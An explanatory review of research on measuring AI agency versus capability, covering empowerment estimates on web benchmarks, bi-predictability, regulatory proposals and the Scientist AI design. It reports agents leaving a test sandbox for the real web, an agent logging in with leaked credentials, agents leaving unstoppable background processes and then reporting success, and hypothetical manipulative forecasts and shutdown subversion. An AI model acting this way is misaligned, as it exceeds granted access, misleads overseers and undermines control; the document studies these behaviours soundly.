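$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(s_* \mid s_t, a_t)}{P(s_* \mid s_t)}\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is what the agent observes now, $a_t$ is its action, and $s_*$ is what it observes at a randomly chosen later step, with nearer steps more likely. Suppose the probability of some later page is one in eight given the current page alone, and one in two given the agent's click as well. If the agent reaches that page, the click contributes 2 bits.

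Three walkers in a long corridor, who can step only left or right, illustrate how skill affects the score. One tosses a coin at every step, one picks an end at random and heads for it, and one always goes right. All three have the same empowerment proper. But after three steps, the coin-tosser's first step carries only 0.31 bits about its position, because the later tosses partly undo it. The first step of the walker that picked an end carries one bit. The walker that always goes right scores zero because its actions have zero entropy, and *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) points out that effective empowerment can't exceed the entropy of the actions.

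An agent scores well if it follows through on its actions and its goals vary. The expert on the grid scored zero because its goal was always the same food. Song and colleagues gave their agents many different goals, so a competent agent could act differently on different occasions.

### Estimating it from text

In a small game, one can count how often each action leads to each later state. That fails on the web, where two pages rarely match word for word. Song and colleagues' method, called EELMA, works as follows:

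1. Let the agent attempt many tasks. Record each observation, the action that followed, and an observation from later in the same run.
2. Use a pretrained language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. Train a small network to recognise which later observation followed a given observation, when the alternatives come from other runs.
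4. Train it to do the same when it also knows the action.
5. For each recorded action, subtract the match score without the action from the match score with it. The average difference estimates the effective empowerment.

Researchers call this kind of training contrastive, because the network learns by contrasting true pairings with false ones.

In the games, Song and colleagues checked the estimates against direct counts, and the two agreed closely. They then had a small language model reword the observations. In a grid game, the average estimate barely changed, from 0.149 to 0.155 bits, against a direct count of 0.134. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three rods, it fell from 0.223 to 0.025 bits, against a direct count of 0.295. They conclude that the method depends on how faithfully the wording preserves the underlying state. Nobody can make the same check on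 the web, where there is no direct count.

### Where the score follows performance

The games give the clearest evidence that effective empowerment depends on skill. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step, the score fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid game and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, and performance dropped too. The model's empowerment proper in any given position had not changed, because the grid and the available moves were the same. The drop came entirely from the moves the model chose, though it may have left some of its capability unused without the instruction.

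Other changes had similar effects. Giving the model its previous three steps raised the score in the Tower of Hanoi from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. Adding boxes to the grid or disks to the puzzle lowered the agents' rewards and widened the gap between their effective empowerment and the theoretical maximum.

The score also depended on the agent's surroundings. On a five-by-five grid, GPT-4o-mini scored lowest when immovable boxes shut it in, higher when there was a way out, and highest when it could push the boxes. As with the prisoner, a low score can reflect confinement or a lack of skill.

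For a more realistic test, Song and colleagues used WebArena, a set of working copies of websites. The sites included a forum modelled on Reddit, the code-hosting site GitLab, an online shop, and the shop's administration pages. For three OpenAI models, the table gives the share of tasks completed and the effective empowerment in bits.

| Domain | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 11%, 0.42 | 14%, 0.51 | 12%, 0.38 |
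| Reddit | 5%, 0.42 | 14%, 0.71 | 17%, 0.39 |
| Shop administration | 9%, 0.36 | 15%, 0.46 | 17%, 0.36 |
| Shopping | 16%, 0.50 | 13%, 0.69 | 15%, 0.55 |

In the first three domains, Song and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between effective empowerment and discounted reward, which gives less credit for a success the more steps it takes. But the averages they publish for the three models give that range only for linear (Pearson) correlations. The rank correlations calculated from those averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

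Three models are too few for either kind of correlation to mean much. With three models, two unrelated measures would show a straight-line correlation of 0.83 or more about one time in five. The order of GPT-4o-mini and o3 is also uncertain. Retraining the estimator on the same Reddit runs gave scores for GPT-4o-mini between 0.37 and 0.47 bits, a much wider range than its lead of 0.03 bits over o3. GPT-4o's lead over both is much too large to be explained by this variation.

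### Where the two part

On Reddit, o3 completed slightly more tasks than GPT-4o but had little more than half of GPT-4o's effective empowerment. This resembles the result for the path-followers, which succeeded equally but differed in autonomy. However, o3 took about 20 steps per success, compared with about 14 for GPT-4o, and an agent that reaches the same end in smaller steps will tend to have less effect with each one. Whether agency and capability diverge here depends on whether capability includes speed. If it does, GPT-4o had both greater capability and greater effective empowerment on Reddit.

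In the shopping domain, effective empowerment had no clear relationship to reward. GPT-4o had the highest empowerment score but completed the fewest tasks. Song and colleagues suggest that the tasks required reasoning about prices, so an agent could navigate the shop easily and still give the wrong answer. If so, the result would reflect a real difference between influence and competence. However, the three models completed 24, 28 and 29 of 187 tasks, a range too narrow for any measure to correlate with success reliably.

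A fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored high while visiting irrelevant sites. In 43 of its 106 Reddit runs, it left the test environment, most often for the real Reddit. An agent that can go anywhere on the internet has many possible futures, and the score doesn't reflect that none of them contains the answer to the user's question.

The score's most instructive failure came on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a retailer. In the retail tasks, where the models achieved very little, weaker versions of Qwen2.5 scored higher than stronger ones because they made more varied mistakes. Each invalid request presumably produced its own error message, so the requests carried information about what the agent would see next.

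Song and colleagues argue theoretically that an agent with high effective empowerment must also earn a good average reward. Their argument assumes that goals are spread evenly over all states, that the agent can reach every state, and that it is more likely to choose actions that bring more reward. The last assumption is close to assuming that the agent is already competent, so the argument does not cover a model that takes many varied but ineffective actions.

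### Diversity scores

The estimator might only detect variety, so Song and colleagues compared effective empowerment with five simpler scores, calculating how well each score's ranking matched the ranking by discounted reward. They pooled four models in four domains for WebArena, and three sizes of Qwen2.5 in two domains for τ-bench.

| Score | WebArena | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Effective empowerment | 0.39 | 0.71 |
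| Entropy of the states visited | 0.16 | −0.71 |
| Entropy of the actions | 0.09 | −0.54 |
| Coverage of possible states | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| Length of the run | −0.12 | −0.54 |
| Share of visited states that were distinct | −0.38 | 0.60 |

Effective empowerment did best on both benchmarks. The share of distinct states was nearly as informative on WebArena, but in the opposite direction, and its sign changed on τ-bench, so using it requires knowing its direction in advance.

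Still, a correlation of 0.39 is weak, accounting for only about 15 per cent of the variation in rank. With 16 points it could easily arise by chance, as could 0.71 with six. Pooling probably lowers the correlation, because some sites offer more places to go whichever model is browsing. GPT-4o-mini scored higher in the shop than o3 did in any of the other three domains. This is expected if the score measures a model and its surroundings together, but it makes the score a poor way to compare capability across sites.

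### A password

In one experiment, Song and colleagues turned off automatic login for the shop's administration pages and left the username and password on another page. In 137 of 182 runs, GPT-4o with memory of its previous step found the credentials and logged in. Logging in let the model do much more, though its weights stayed the same. Typing valid credentials scored 0.365 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.127.

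The experiment suggests that the score could help detect an agent gaining access to something, even if nobody listed that event in advance. However, true mutual information can't be negative, so the estimate of −0.127 bits is off by at least 0.127 bits, which is more than the gap between GPT-4o and o3 in the same domain. Song and colleagues attribute such values to limited data and approximation, and advise caution where models rarely succeed.

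So the mismatches have different causes. The negative values come from faulty measurement, and the shopping result may just be noise. The varied mistakes in the retail tasks are probably real but useless influence, like the board of switches unrelated to anyone's goals. In those tasks, the error is treating the score as a measure of capability. None of the experiments raised a model's skill while holding its effective empowerment fixed, so they don't establish a double dissociation.

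### Bi-predictability

Hafez and colleagues object that empowerment measures influence in one direction only, from agent to environment. In *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, they propose *bi-predictability*, the share of all the uncertainty in an interaction that its two sides resolve for each other:

$$P = \frac{I(S,A;S')}{H(S)+H(A)+H(S')}$$

where $S$ is the agent's state or observation, $A$ its action and $S'$ the outcome. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either side, so $P$ is at most a half. (For entangled quantum systems, it can reach 1.) Hafez and colleagues say that it must be lower still once a system chooses actions.

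A lamp is equally likely to be on or off. If nobody touches it, its next state matches its present one, so $P$ is 1/(1 + 0 + 1), or a half. If someone tosses a coin to decide whether to press the switch, the lamp's present state, the decision and the next state each have one bit of entropy. The first two together determine the third, so $P$ is 1/(1 + 1 + 1), or a third.

Hafez and colleagues tested these predictions on three kinds of system. In 600 simulations of a double pendulum, which has no actions, $P$ averaged between 0.47 and 0.48. For 21 trained versions of the simulated running robot from their monitoring experiment, $P$ averaged 0.33.

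The third test used conversations, totalling 4,574 turns, between a small language model and three larger ones that acted as its teachers. For this test, the researchers computed $P$ from the frequencies of words and word fragments. It correlated with the similarity between prompt and response in 29 of 34 conditions, but with another model's rating of the response's quality in only 15. $P$ also changed every time they inserted a contradiction, a change of topic or an irrelevant remark. This is weaker evidence that $P$ tracks meaning than it seems, because an irrelevant remark also changes the vocabulary.

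The weaker link with quality suggests that bi-predictability and competence can differ, much as the robot's information measures could detect a disturbance that its reward did not. But the weaker link does not show that bi-predictability measures agency.

### What a third means

A follow-up paper, *The Informational Cost of Agency* (Hafez, Reid and Nazeri, 2026), treats the drop from a half to a third as a signature of agency. It attributes the drop to actions that depend on observations, because such actions use up part of the uncertainty before any outcome occurs.

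The lamp example casts doubt on this explanation, because the coin-tosser ignores the lamp and $P$ is still exactly a third. $P$ fell because the formula has another entropy in the denominator. Whenever state and action fully determine the outcome and the three entropies are equal, $P$ is a third, whether the actions come from an expert, a novice or a coin toss.

The researchers' method of estimating $P$ may push it towards the same value. They calculated $P$ from windows of 300 time steps, after sorting the robot's many measurements into combined categories. If the categories were so fine that nearly every time step had its own, all three entropies would approach $\log_2 300 = 8.2$ bits, and $P$ would approach a third for any data. Shuffling the recorded outcomes would show how large this effect is, because it would remove any real connection between action and outcome but leave the artefact.

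The test of agency has a related problem, which lies in the requirement that prediction be harder in one direction of time than in the other. Hafez and colleagues measure this by

$$\Delta H = H(S' \mid S,A) - H(S,A \mid S') = H(S') - H(S,A)$$

If the system's statistics are steady, $H(S')$ equals $H(S)$, so $\Delta H$ is $-H(A \mid S)$. Requiring $\Delta H$ to be nonzero then repeats the requirement that the state not fully determine the action. The robot's value of −0.56 bits mostly shows that its actions were not fully predictable from its state. The two papers interpret the minus sign in opposite ways. By the definition, it means that inferring the state and action from the outcome is harder than predicting the outcome, as the earlier paper says.

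The coin-tosser at the lamp therefore passes the whole test, and so does a language model that picks its words partly at random. Setting the randomness to zero would make the same model fail, although its knowledge would be unchanged. Agency in this sense can vary independently of capability, but only because it amounts to unpredictable action that has some effect.

### The verdict on current AI

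Hafez and colleagues accept that robots and language models learn, but they conclude that current AI has agency and not intelligence because it lacks self-monitoring and adaptation.

Their criterion for self-monitoring is that a system compute $P$ from its own stream of observations, actions and outcomes. Existing systems were unlikely to meet it, because the authors had only just introduced $P$. They see a biological precedent in the thalamus, a part of the brain that receives copies of both sensory signals and motor commands. But they don't claim that the thalamus calculates $P$, so a strict reading of the criterion leaves open whether people are intelligent.

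A looser version that only requires a system to notice when it can no longer handle a situation is more reasonable. Some evidence suggests that language-model agents do badly on it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that turned short-lived requests into permanent background processes with no way to stop, then reported success and moved on. It concludes that these agents lack a model of their own competence.

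Hafez and colleagues' claim that language models cannot adapt is weaker. They base it on the fact that designers and users fix the models' vocabulary and settings. But the agents in *Agents of Chaos* could install software, run any command and change their own configuration, which gives them some ability to reorganise what they can observe and do, even if they lack the skill to use it well.

Hafez and colleagues propose using a separate program to supply the missing self-monitoring by tracking $P$ while the agent works. They have tested whether this program detects disturbances, but they haven't tested the part that would adjust the agent in response. So they haven't yet shown that adding what they call intelligence makes a system more capable.

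### Rules that change with use

Adaptation is also central to a proposal by Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*. They argue that outward behaviour is a poor guide to agency, and sort systems by how they transform their inputs:

- **Class I** systems react without memory. The output is the input, scaled and with some noise: $R_t = \alpha_t I_t + \varepsilon_t$.
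- **Class II** systems can have memory, but they follow a fixed rule $\mathcal{T}$: $R_t = \mathcal{T}[I_t] + \varepsilon_t$.
- **Class III** systems change their own rule in the light of what they have done: $\mathcal{T}_{t+1} = \mathcal{G}(\mathcal{T}_t, R_t)$.

Only Class III systems can be agents, though belonging to the class isn't enough to make a system one.

Kagan and colleagues simulated an example of each. A simple thermostat switched instantly between two levels of response. A memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received, responded with a lag that reflected its recent history, but it settled into a repeating loop. A third device, a memristor with slow feedback that adjusted its sensitivity and baseline, produced a loop that kept drifting. When the researchers sped up the input from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second, the sensitivity of the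 memristor with feedback rose, while that of the plain memristor settled at a constant value.

None of these devices has a task, so the simulations don't test whether agency and competence vary together. But the definitions allow a system to have one without the other. The adaptive memristor belongs to Class III although it can't do anything useful. AlphaGo's policy network plays Go at a high level, but it would be at most Class II because its weights are fixed and it has no memory of earlier positions. Orseau and colleagues, by contrast, count the network as an agent.

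The boundary between the two higher classes is less firm than it appears from the equations. The plain memristor's response also changes with experience, but Kagan and colleagues treat the changing quantity as part of its state and the rule as fixed. The adaptive device could be described the same way by counting its sensitivity and baseline as part of its state, since the rule that updates them never changes. Abel and colleagues made this objection to measures of adaptation in general. Kagan and colleagues reject that view because it would make agency a property of the observer's perspective, but their own classes also seem to depend on what the observer chooses to count as part of the state.

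The paper does not classify language models, and their class depends on what counts as part of their state. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, but the text it has already produced alters how it responds to the next message. If that text counts as part of the model's state, the model is in Class II and can't be an agent, but if it counts as a change to the model's rule, the model is in Class III and might be one. This choice doesn't affect the model's answers or its score on any benchmark.

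## A proposal to regulate agency instead of capability

Many proposed rules for AI depend on what a system can do, or on how much computing power its developers used to train it. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes limiting a system's agency instead. It treats agency as independent of intelligence, so a regulator could restrict what drives a language-model agent without making the model less intelligent.

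According to the proposal, existing benchmarks for agents mix up agency and capability. Most benchmarks, such as τ-bench, count completed tasks, and an agent can fail a task either because it lacks the skill or because it gave up.

### Three dimensions

Boddy and Joseph split agency into three dimensions:

- **Preference rigidity** is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences and ways of deciding, whatever the task in hand requires.
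- **Independent operation** is how far it proceeds without human oversight, making reasonable assumptions instead of repeatedly asking for clarification.
- **Goal persistence** is how steadily it pursues a goal despite obstacles, changing its strategy when the first one fails.

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a train to Newcastle on Friday. A rigid agent buys the cheapest ticket even if the user is in a hurry. An independent one assumes the user means this Friday. A persistent one tries another website when the first crashes.

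Boddy and Joseph chose these dimensions because they appear most often in writing on agency, from biology to law, and don't claim the list is complete. One obvious omission is influence. An agent that can only draft emails would get the same three scores as an otherwise identical agent that can also make payments.

### Sliders for agency

To measure the three dimensions, Boddy and Joseph would look inside the model. As a language model processes text, each layer adds to a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, which later layers read. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights chosen to predict something of interest. In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues used such probes to read a chatbot's impression of its user's age, gender, education and social status, and gave users sliders to change it. The "agency sliders" would work in a similar way:

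1. Run the model through scenarios of several steps that involve one dimension, such as persistence, and record its internal activity.
2. Train two probes on the recordings. The reader probe gives a score for persistence, and the control probe gives a direction in which to push the activity.
3. Find the layers where a push has the largest effect on tasks that played no part in the training.
4. Choose a target score between −1 and 1.
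5. While the agent works, push its activity in the chosen direction until the reader's score reaches the target.

The push is a simple addition:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha_d\,v_{d,\ell}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activity at layer $\ell$, $v_{d,\ell}$ is the direction for dimension $d$, and $\alpha_d$ is the strength of the push. A strength of 1 moves the reader's output by one standard deviation, as measured on a fixed set of calibration tasks. If an agent's persistence reads one standard deviation too high, the controller starts with $\alpha_d = -1$ and makes $\alpha_d$ more negative if the next reading is still too high.

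Boddy and Joseph hypothesise that probes can measure and control agency. They report no experiment and say the approach still needs empirical validation.

The controller might bring the reader's score to its target without changing the agent's behavior. Arghal and colleagues could read a map from a language model's activity, but altering that activity in a single layer didn't change the model's moves. The third step of the procedure guards against this by choosing layers for their effect, but once the agent is running, the controller checks only the score.

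Boddy and Joseph also say that the calibration would make a slider setting mean the same thing for every model. That seems too hopeful. Moving the slider by one standard deviation could take one model from giving up at once to trying ten times, and another from nine tries to ten. A regulator who wanted to compare companies would have to calibrate the sliders against behaviour.

The best argument for probes is that an agent might disguise its intentions in what it writes, but its internal activity is harder to fake. However, a probe can only detect what it learned from its training scenarios. If the persistent agents in them were also the successful ones, the probe might learn to detect success rather than persistence.

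### Persistence and independence as skills

Preference rigidity seems the most likely to be independent of capability. An agent needs no skill to buy the cheapest ticket every time. A more capable agent might even be less rigid, because it would notice when a traveller is in a hurry.

Independent operation is harder to separate from capability, because its definition includes the word "reasonable". One agent might check the user's calendar, find a meeting in Newcastle on Friday and book a ticket for that day. Another might book the same ticket without checking anything. Neither asks a question, so they are equally independent if measured by the number of questions they ask. If only reasonable assumptions count, the agent that checked the calendar scores higher, but only because it is better at the job.

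The definition of persistence has the same problem. A fly that keeps hitting a window pane is persistent in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't adapt its strategy. To adapt, an agent has to notice that it has failed, work out why, and think of something else to try. So independent operation and goal persistence, as Boddy and Joseph define them, will probably rise as models become more capable, even if the models are no more inclined to keep trying.

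A narrower definition might avoid this by counting only whether an agent tries again, not how well it does. The small models in *Just Do It!?* often tried to continue but failed, which suggests that trying and succeeding can be scored separately. But whether a model tries to continue may also depend on its ability. Weak models miss signs that they should stop, and a strong model may persist because its second attempt usually works.

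If the sliders worked, researchers could use them to test whether agency is independent of capability. They would turn down an agent's persistence and check that it gave up sooner on long tasks but answered single questions just as well. Then they would train the same model to answer those questions better and check that its persistence hadn't changed, using obstacles that were equally hard for it before and after training. Together, the two results would be a double dissociation within one system.

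Turning down an agent's persistence would make it finish fewer long tasks. The agent would keep its underlying capability, since turning persistence back up would restore its performance. But a company required to keep persistence low could not get that performance back, so limits on agency would have a practical downside even if agency and capability were fully independent.

### Four uses for a measure of agency

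Boddy and Joseph suggest four ways to use the measurements, which differ in how much they rely on independence.

The first use is mandatory testing before release, like crash tests for cars. Testers would put an agent under adversarial conditions and check that it stayed controllable and within its assigned limits. The second use is insurance, where insurers would charge more for high-agency systems in sensitive fields unless the developers added safeguards, as car insurers once pushed for airbags. Neither use requires agency to be independent of capability. An insurer only needs a score that predicts claims, though it would also want to know what the agent has access to, which the sliders don't measure.

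Limits by domain depend much more on agency being separable from capability, because they aim to keep even a highly capable system at low agency in a sensitive setting. In one of Boddy and Joseph's examples, an agent in critical infrastructure has low rigidity and little independence, but high persistence so that it is reliable. A research assistant might have more independence.

The most drastic use is a hard ceiling, similar to an emission standard, above which nobody could develop or deploy a system. This requires either a single level of agency or a separate ceiling for each dimension, and Boddy and Joseph give no rule for combining the three scores. Without such a rule, it isn't clear whether the infrastructure agent has more agency than the research assistant. And if persistence and independence partly measure skill, a ceiling on them would also limit capability.

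### Scoring behaviour, code and supervision

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, do give a rule for combining scores. Their Functional Intentionality Test rates an AI system's behaviour from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition (acting without being prompted), temporal commitment (keeping to a plan over time) and coherence. The overall score is the plain average:

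$$\text{FIT} = \frac{P + F + V + T + C}{5}$$

A system that scores below 1 is at level 0, and levels 1 to 4 start at scores of 1, 2, 3 and 3.6. Under the proposal, supervision should become stricter as the level rises. Chiappetta and Mahari imagine an assistant that drafts contracts for a lawyer, revises clauses unprompted and persists from one draft to the next. They give it a score of about 3.0, which is level 3, and suggest requiring the lawyer to approve its key clauses.

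That score is exactly on a boundary. If the assistant had 3 on every dimension and a second rater gave it 2 for foresight, its average would fall to 2.8 and it would drop to level 2. The average can also hide important differences. A system with 4 for purpose, volition and commitment, 3 for coherence and 0 for foresight also averages 3.0, but it would pursue its plans with no idea of the consequences and so needs different precautions. Chiappetta and Mahari therefore recommend looking at the separate dimensions when choosing safeguards. They also say that nobody has validated the test and that the reliability of human raters is an open question.

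The test separates agency from capability less well than the sliders might, because foresight is a skill. If the contract assistant became better at spotting legal risks, its score would rise. One suggested way to lower a score is to limit how far ahead a system plans, which would reduce its foresight. This looks like a bad trade for a contract drafter, because the system would miss more of the liabilities that worry the lawyer.

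Two other proposals avoid the problem by leaving the model's abilities out of the score. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, inspect the code that connects a model to its tools and users, and score what that code lets the agent affect and how much oversight it provides for. They do this without running the agent. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels of increasing autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An observer can only watch and, if necessary, stop the agent.

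On both scales, a developer can lower an agent's autonomy score by adding an approval step, without changing the model. Replacing the model with a stronger one would generally not change the score. The scales separate autonomy from capability this cleanly because they measure the permissions people have given an agent, which can't show whether the agent would respect those permissions.

Records of actual use reflect how a model is deployed as well as what it can do. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems were completing 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. Better models probably explain part of the rise, but the share could also have risen because staff checked the same models less often.

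| Measure | Evidence | What it describes | Would a more capable model score higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency sliders | Activity inside the model | The model | Probably, on two of three dimensions |
| Functional Intentionality Test | Behaviour in set tasks | The model with its memory and tools | Yes, at least on foresight |
| Code inspection | The code around the model | The deployment | Generally not |
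| User's role | How the user and agent share control | The deployment | Not unless the user's role changes |
| Share of lightly supervised work | Company records | The deployment | Often, because people trust it with more |

A regulator would need to measure both how a model behaves and what its deployment lets it do. A model that readily accepts correction could be fairly safe even with the company's passwords, and one that resists correction could be fairly safe if it has no access to anything. A deployment score would flag only the first.

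Some specialists doubt that agency is the right target. In *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) summarise a workshop of more than 40 experts. They report no consensus on what an AI agent is, and warn that arguing over the word can distract from what a system can do and what its deployment makes possible. The warning is fair about labels but less persuasive against scoring each trait separately, and they themselves recommend describing systems by their autonomy, learning capacity and goal-directedness.

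### The precursor traits in the Sanders–Casar bill

American legislators have so far focused more on capability. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would ban any system that outperforms people in most cognitive domains, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on systems whose training took at least $10^{25}$ operations, a threshold that does not measure agency.

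The bill would also ban systems with any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe five of them.

| Precursor trait | Capability or autonomy? |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Capability |
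| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Capability |
| Getting round restrictions to hack into computers | Mostly capability |
| Deceiving humans | Capability as worded, though the worry is about autonomy |
| Modifying its own functions | Mostly autonomy |

A system that only answered questions could have either of the first two traits. Hacking takes skill, but a system that gets around restrictions without being told to is also acting on its own. Self-modification comes closest to autonomy, but it depends partly on deployment, because an agent can rewrite its configuration only if someone has given it access.

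Roll Call describes deception and self-modification as capacities, so a system that could deceive people but never did would still be illegal. That makes the ban very broad. Reason points out that the sponsors themselves say today's models can already automate research and get around restrictions to hack into computers.

Boddy and Joseph's ceiling on agency would sort systems differently from the Sanders–Casar bill. A passive program that greatly accelerated AI research would violate the bill but could stay under the ceiling. The same might be true of Scientist AI, a proposed system without goals of its own. A stubborn, unsupervised agent of modest ability could comply with the bill but exceed the ceiling.

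The two approaches are closest on shutdown. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, lists subverting shutdown commands among the "dangerous capabilities" whose removal a new federal agency would supervise. Many agents that can run commands on a computer could interfere with a shutdown. A test of what they can do under instruction would not show whether they would try, which depends on goal persistence.

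## Scientist AI, a proposal for capability without agency

A limit on AI agency would have little appeal if every system within it were weak. Scientist AI is a plan for a very capable system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed it in 2025, after AI safety researchers had debated similar ideas for more than a decade.

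### Google Maps and its critics

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, started the argument in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), his review of a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He complained that the charity had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to take or ignore.

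In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would score highest on some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool then displays that action, its likely results and some alternatives, while the agent carries the action out. The capability comes from the calculation, so a programmer could remove the agency by changing only what the program does afterwards. Karnofsky suspected, without much confidence, that any intelligent program has to score actions before taking them, which would make this change possible in general. A tool could request more data if it needed it, and a tool used to design better tools could stop after a set number of rounds.

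Eliezer Yudkowsky answered for the charity in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), arguing that displaying a plan can do harm. The program has to choose one explanation from many, so it needs a standard for choosing. If that standard is the effect on the user, the program chooses its words for their consequences. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The program replies that death is certain, because it predicts that the patient's despair will make the forecast come true at no cost.

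He also doubted that users could check the answers. A user can easily check a route on a map, but Deep Blue chooses a chess move by searching a tree of billions of positions. Nobody can tell from reading a DNA sequence whether the protein it codes for will fold as predicted. The user's right to refuse therefore offers less protection as the tool becomes more capable.

Yudkowsky showed that Karnofsky's change removes only one kind of agency. A program that can only print text has little direct influence, but it can still be goal-directed if it chooses the text to influence what readers do next. Yudkowsky didn't show that tool AI is impossible, and he wasn't trying to.

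The essayist Gwern Branwen later argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that even a safe tool wouldn't stay a tool for long, because agents would be more useful and more intelligent. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed a middle option between tools and agents. It described general capability as a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task and bounded resources. Developing new services would itself be one of these services. Some services would act, so they aren't tools in Karnofsky's sense, but each one's goal would end with its task.

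### Three pillars

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide agency into three "pillars", each of which comes in degrees:

- **Intelligence** is the ability to acquire knowledge and use it, including by reasoning.
- **Affordances** are the actions open to a system, and so its scope for changing the world. Someone with locked-in syndrome has none, in their view, however intelligent the person is.
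- **Goal-directedness** is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another when all else is equal.

A chess program is goal-directed by this definition because it prefers winning to losing. A picture-sorting program trained only to give accurate probabilities is not goal-directed, but it would have a preference if its developers penalized mistakes about cats twice as heavily as other mistakes.

Boddy and Joseph treat agency and intelligence as independent, whereas Bengio and colleagues treat intelligence as one of three parts of agency, along with goal-directedness and affordances. Their proposal depends on whether intelligence can grow while the other two stay small. They argue that a system needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most disasters of that kind. Scientist AI is supposed to have as much intelligence as possible, no goal-directedness and few affordances.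 They restrict both goal-directedness and affordances in case one restriction fails.

Empowerment measures something close to affordances. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures something close to goal-directedness, as long as the goal concerns something outside the system. A perfect predictor gets the highest possible MEG score with respect to its own accuracy, but Bengio and colleagues don't count accuracy as a goal in this sense. They want the score to be zero with respect to the events the system predicts.

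### From human text to a probability

The design has four stages:

1. Rewrite the training data so that each claim becomes a record of who made it and when. "The Earth is flat" becomes "this author wrote, on this date, that the Earth is flat".
2. Propose theories that would explain the records, including whether each claim is true. Give more weight to theories that are short and that predict the records well.
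3. When a user asks a question, estimate the probability of an answer by averaging over the theories.
4. Estimate how likely the answer is to cause harm if released, and withhold it if the risk is too high.

In symbols, the probability of an answer $Y$ to a question $X$, given data $D$, is

$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\,P(Y \mid X, T)$$

where $T$ runs over the theories. Suppose one theory of a disease has a weight of 0.8 and implies that a drug will work with probability 0.9, while a rival theory has a weight of 0.2 and implies a probability of 0.1. The answer is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. A system that wanted the drug approved might prefer to report 0.95, but only 0.74 is correct given the theories and their weights. Since exact averages over many theories are too slow to compute, a neural network would learn to approximate them.

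The first stage deals with goals that a system might pick up from its training text. An ordinary language model learns to continue text as people would, so it may learn to flatter, lie and try to stay alive as people do. The rewritten data presents a lie as a fact about the person who told it, so the system is trained to explain the lie rather than imitate it.

The preference for short theories is meant to keep hidden agendas out of the world model. Each extra bit in a theory halves its prior weight, so ten bits of "agentic instructions" would make it 1,024 times less likely a priori. As with universal intelligence, these lengths depend on the language used to write the theories, so the penalty's reliability depends on the choice of language.

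Bengio and colleagues also want the system to keep no memory of earlier queries, so that it has nowhere to store a plan between them. Users could ask the system to assume that nobody will read its forecast, which would remove any reason to shape the forecast for readers.

Science also requires experiments, and Scientist AI could propose them without favoring any particular result. It would look for experiments with a high expected information gain, which is the mutual information between the result and the correct theory. The gain is one bit if a test would distinguish two equally likely theories with certainty, and zero if both theories predict the same result. People would run the tests and add the results to the data.

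*The Scientist AI*, a later overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, divides the work between a generator and an estimator. The generator proposes hypotheses and arguments, and can be creative or even misleading. The estimator estimates how probable they are, and only the estimator has to be neutral.

### A forecast that steers

A predictor with few affordances still has some, because people act on its forecasts. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a walker on a line. At each step, the predictor announces the probability that the walker will go right. If the announced probability is between a quarter and three quarters, the walker goes right with exactly that probability.

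Every announcement in that range is accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to choose one over another. A predictor could announce three quarters whenever the walker is left of position 5 and one quarter whenever it is right of position 5. The walker would then tend to end up near 5, even though every forecast was accurate.

The predictor has some influence whether or not it has a goal. Its choice between announcing a quarter and three quarters can convey 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits to the walker's next step, which is its one-step empowerment. MEG would distinguish a predictor that steers the walker towards 5 from one that always announces a half, but empowerment would not, because both could have made the same announcements.

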